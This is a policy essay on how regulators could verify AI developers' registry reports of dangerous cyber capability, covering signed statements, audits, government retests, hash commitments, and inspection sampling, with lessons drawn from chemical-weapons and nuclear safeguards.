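| Auditor reading the evaluation file | Yes, unless the developer forged the file | Partly | Only if the auditor can look beyond the file |
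| Government retest | Checks the model's ability, not the committee's decision | Partly, by comparing results | Yes, for models the government can obtain |
| Salted hash of the file | Shows only that the file hasn't changed | No | No |

### A signed statement

The easiest check is to have a senior person at Harrow sign the entry. The safety committee sends it to the chief executive, who asks staff whether anything is wrong or missing, then signs and files it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. One who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison, which is a strong reason to question staff before signing.

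The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would fine developers up to $1 million per day for each violation of its reporting rules. Its ban on knowingly false statements covers transparency reports but not the confidential reports on incidents and internal use. The ban exempts honest statements that were reasonable at the time. A general federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. A registry law could also require developers to certify that they have left nothing out.

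Suppose a registry law copied the bill's fine. If Harrow hid its crossing from 6 March, when the entry was due, until release on 1 September, it could owe up to $179 million for the 179 days. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about $36 million. A company with billions in revenue might accept that risk for a six-month lead over its rivals, though the threat of prison might deter its executives.

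Prosecutors would still have to prove what the signer knew. If Harrow's chief executive sincerely trusts a bad test, the entry is misleading even though the statement is truthful.

### An auditor in Harrow's building

An auditor can read the evaluation file at Harrow's offices and leave without a copy. The visit might go as follows:

1. The auditor compares the entry with the committee's minutes, checking the date, the level and whether the finding was precautionary.
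2. She picks ten of the forty networks at random and reads the raw logs to see whether Harrow counted the results correctly.
3. She has Harrow's staff rerun some of the attacks while she watches.
4. She interviews the outside specialists who disagreed about how realistic the networks were.
5. She signs a short finding that describes what she checked but includes none of the tasks.

If Harrow had recorded false results for four of the forty networks, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. But sampling can't detect a forged log that looks genuine, so the auditor also reruns some attacks.

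The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it timely access to records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of published material. To protect secrets, the developer could make the auditor read on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report would describe its methods and any material departures from the developer's framework. Within 30 days, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

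This audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. If Harrow's framework allowed a test on one badly built network, an auditor could truthfully report that Harrow had complied.

For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill would add licensed assessors, who would judge whether the framework itself was adequate. At least every six months, an assessor would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The lead assessor would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, and that the assessing firm had no conflicts of interest. The report would also have to disclose any material limits on the assessor's access.

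The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". That power would suit a registry. If officials doubted Harrow's entry, they could have a different firm repeat the work, and the officials would not need to see the networks.

The bill would bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but developers would still choose their auditors, and a firm that wants to be hired again may go easy on its client. The bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so their main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence.

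There may also be too few qualified auditors. California already gives government bodies a role in verifying what developers report, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the state needs to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations and assessments. Outside auditing at least has political support. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that large developers and safety advocates both backed it, according to Saxena.

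### Four levels of assurance

Two firms could both claim to have audited Harrow even if one spent three weeks asking its model questions and the other spent a year reading its records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates and costs in the table are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

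| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, company documents, some interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
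| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, decision records, partial access to the model's internal workings | Selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and computing records | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027; could be several million dollars a year |
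| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise visits, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027; could be several million dollars a year |

The visit to Harrow's offices resembles AAL-2, because the auditor reproduces some results instead of relying on what the company tells her. She can confirm the entry and look for weaknesses in the test. But she would need the computing records available at AAL-3 to tell whether Harrow had trained another model that it never mentioned.

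Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits on that schedule would do little to find missing entries. The researchers expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 to become possible on the dates above only if large investments began soon.

They also want a finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If better tools let Harrow-3 break into thirty networks instead of nine, an audit of the March test would no longer describe the model well. A registry should show each audit's date and assurance level, and mark the audit as out of date after a change like this.

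### A government retest

A government can test the model itself instead of relying on Harrow's evidence. Harrow provides a version without the usual safeguards, and officials run their own hacking tests on it and compare the result with the entry. Harrow's networks stay private, and a separate test is less likely to share any mistakes in Harrow's own test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert level. The second kind, a task called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview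 finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI published the success rates, the number of attempts, and the limit on how much text the model could process. It warned that a higher limit would probably produce better results. It also said that the networks had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its post contains no challenge tasks or attack logs, although it refers to a paper that describes The Last Ones in more detail. Readers can therefore judge the evidence fairly well without seeing the test. For a registry, officials could keep the scores in a restricted report and publish only whether their findings were consistent with the entry.

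Companies that test models for developers publish similar figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This was an outside test but not a government one, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on it.

#### When the results disagree

A failed retest doesn't prove that a developer's entry is wrong. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack industrial controls. A success is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time.

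Results from small tests also vary by chance. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported newer AISI results in which Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial test in three. If a model's true success rate were 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Officials who retested Harrow-3 and got a different result should investigate the difference before accusing Harrow of lying.

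#### Getting hold of the model

Officials can test only the models they have access to. AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and AISI's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no other organisation outside the United States had access either. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold the models they launched on 22 September until US authorities had tested them. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

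American officials also depend on developers' cooperation. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, makes "voluntary agreements" with developers and leads unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A registry law would need to give officials the right to test covered models, or a developer could refuse whenever it expected a bad result.

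If officials run the test on Harrow's computers, Harrow may see the questions, but if Harrow hands over the model's weights, they could be stolen. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that shields data even from the computer's owner, could keep both the questions and the weights secret. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in production. NIST reports that the American center has a research agreement with OpenMined.

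A secret government test also needs checking, since even careful test-makers write flawed questions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do this. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. They could examine the NSA's classified cyber test, but federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

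### A hash of the evaluation file

Harrow could edit its evaluation file between March and an inspection in October. A cryptographic commitment would expose the change without showing anyone the file in the meantime. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short string. One widely used formula, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters. If Harrow changed even one letter in the file, the string would be different.

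1. On 2 March, Harrow gathers its logs, scoring rules and committee minutes into one file.
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, and adds it to the start of the file.
3. It hashes the two together and deposits the 64 characters with the registry, which records the time.
4. Harrow keeps the file and the salt.
5. In October, an inspector goes to Harrow's offices, hashes the same file and salt, and compares the result with the deposit.

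If the hashes match, the inspector is reading the file Harrow had in March. Harrow couldn't realistically prepare an honest file and a flattering one with the same hash, since finding two such files would take about 2^128 attempts.

#### Why the salt matters

Without a salt, outsiders could work out some hashed contents by guessing. Suppose Harrow hashed a one-page summary in a standard format, with a score from 0 to 40, one of five categories, one of two levels, and a date in the past year. There are only 41 × 5 × 2 × 365 = 149,650 possible summaries. A laptop could hash all of them in about a second and find the one that matched, revealing Harrow's score. With a random 256-bit salt, outsiders would have to try about 10^77 possible salts for each summary, which makes the search hopeless.

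A full set of logs is much harder to guess than a summary, but the salt is still useful. Without it, a rival with a leaked copy of the logs could hash the copy to confirm that it was genuine. Harrow must therefore keep the salt secret until the inspection.

Harrow could also hash each network's log separately, each with its own salt, and then hash the list of those hashes. An inspector could then check one network's log against the deposit without seeing the other thirty-nine logs.

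#### What the hash leaves out

A hash contains no information about the quality of a test. The records of a careful test on forty realistic networks, the records of a sloppy test on one, and a blank page all produce 64 characters that look equally random. If Harrow invented its logs on 1 March and deposited the hash the next day, the inspector would still find a match in October, so the inspector has to read the file and judge it.

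Harrow could also deposit several hashes and later produce whichever file looked best, or claim to have lost the salt. The registry could stop this by accepting one deposit per determination, adding later versions without replacing the first, and treating a file that Harrow can't produce as a violation. If developers also deposited a hash of the test plan before each test, an inspector would find out if Harrow dropped its ten worst networks from the plan after seeing the results.

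Depositing a hash takes little effort and could strengthen other checks. For example, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A deposited hash would show whether the archived copy matched the original.

### Looking for missing entries

A developer may leave a crossing unreported to avoid stronger safeguards. Because an unreported crossing has no registry entry, inspectors have to pick models and look for crossings themselves. Suppose Harrow has three unreported crossings and inspectors have an independent 20% chance of finding each one. The chance that they miss all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so they have a 48.8% chance of finding at least one. In general, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of finding each crossing and n is the number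 of crossings.

The 20% is the product of the audit rate, which is the share of models that inspectors examine, and the chance that their tests reveal a dangerous capability when a model has one. If inspectors examine a quarter of all models with tests that catch 80% of crossings, the chance of finding a given crossing is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The table gives the chance of finding at least one of the three crossings for other combinations.

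| Share of models examined | Tests catch 80% of crossings | Tests catch 40% | Tests catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.8% | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 78.4% | 48.8% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Better tests are as valuable as more inspections. Doubling the number of models examined achieves nothing if the tests become half as likely to catch a crossing. Inspectors who examine every model with tests that catch only one crossing in ten are less likely to discover a crossing than inspectors who examine a quarter of the models with good tests.

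The chance of finding at least one crossing can make an inspection scheme look better than it is. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each of the three crossings, they have less than a 1% chance of finding them all. But finding one would justify a closer look at everything else Harrow had done.

The independence assumption can also overstate the chance of discovery. If Harrow hides all three crossings and inspectors visit one developer in five, chosen at random, they can find a crossing only if they choose Harrow, so their chance of a discovery is at most 20%, not 48.8%. The tests can also all miss the same thing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the inspectors know how to draw out the kind of hacking Harrow's models do, and otherwise their tests miss it every time. Examining every model would then give them a 40% chance of finding anything, about half the figure in the table.

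A clean inspection should therefore reassure officials only a little. Suppose they think it equally likely that Harrow is hiding three crossings or none. If an inspection with a 48.8% chance of discovering a crossing finds nothing, the probability that Harrow is hiding three falls from 50% to about 34%. If the chance of discovery was 78.4%, the probability falls to about 18%.

Inspectors also need a complete list of models to choose from. If Harrow keeps a model secret, that model has no chance of being inspected, however many declared models inspectors examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised reports on how the centres are used. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with undeclared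 training, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Tips from staff would help too, because an engineer may already know about a hidden model.

### Managed access to chemical plants

Chemical weapons inspectors have a similar problem, since a factory they need to search may also hold legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a government that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The host can then use "managed access" to protect information unrelated to chemical weapons.

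The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. But if the host covers a machine, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that the machine has no forbidden use.

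Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, OPCW staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the treaty.

The limited chemical analysis would be especially useful for AI. An auditor could bring software that read Harrow's logs inside the building and reported only whether the nine break-ins recorded in the file had occurred. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see. The duty to offer other evidence is also worth copying. Harrow could hide the details of an attack but would then have to satisfy the auditor in another way, perhaps by repeating the attack on a new network while she watched the outcome.

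Inspections that depend on an accusation may never happen. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, while routine inspections of declared plants took place every year. Choosing developers for inspection on a fixed schedule or at random would spare officials from having to accuse anyone.

### Public conclusions about nuclear material

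The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how an inspector can publish a conclusion and keep the evidence private. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and laboratories to weapons. Under its standard agreement with countries, it can't publish what it learns in inspections, except for summaries approved by its governing board and the countries concerned. Each year it sends member governments a confidential report and publishes a short statement of its conclusions.

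The IAEA's wording depends on how much it could check. For a country with a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, the IAEA can conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It does so only after finding no sign of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. If it lacks the basis for that conclusion, it may conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

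The agency learned in Iraq why the difference matters. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors had regularly checked the material that Iraq declared and reported nothing wrong. After the war, they found a large secret weapons programme that Iraq had left out of its declarations, some of it close to buildings they had been visiting. Governments responded by creating the additional protocol in 1997.

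A registry could adopt similarly graded conclusions:

- "The entry matches the evaluation file."
- "An independent assessor reproduced the main result."
- "Inspectors found no undeclared models in the developer's computing records."

Each sentence would reveal almost nothing about the forty networks. Publishing only what the inspectors concluded would also stop a developer from presenting a check of its paperwork as proof that it hid nothing.

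### The reply that AI has no agreed measurement

Critics can object that nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, while hacking ability has no comparable unit of measurement. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which somebody could make a bomb, and laboratories in different countries can agree on what a kilogram is.

Recent results from the UK's AISI support the objection. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two newer models did much better than that trend predicted. Help Net Security reports that both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set, even with a limit on the text they could process. Without the limit, AISI couldn't have calculated the task lengths reliably. AISI warned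 against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

Agreed standards may take time. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. AISI hopes to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements.

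Nuclear measurement is less exact than the objection implies. At a large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the uncertainty in a year's measurements can exceed 8 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. An AI inspector could similarly combine a retest with logs, interviews and meeting minutes. But additional evidence can't settle a disagreement between two experts about how many break-ins on imitation networks would mean a real water company is in danger, so the objection is serious for any claim that a test was sound.

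The objection is weaker for the rest of an entry. An inspector doesn't need an agreed unit of hacking ability to establish when Harrow's committee met, whether the file has changed, and whether the logs show nine break-ins. An auditor can fairly conclude at most that the committee's judgement was reasonable on the evidence. The published finding should use those words, not state that the auditor verified the model's level.

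Computing power is easier to count, and Belfield bases his comparison with nuclear energy on it. Frontier training needs expensive, visible infrastructure. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often discover them only after training a model.

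The nuclear precedent is therefore most useful for finding undeclared models, but even there Belfield's plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. Inspectors who monitored data centres might find a secret training run, but they would miss a new set of tools that let Harrow-3 break into thirty networks without further training.
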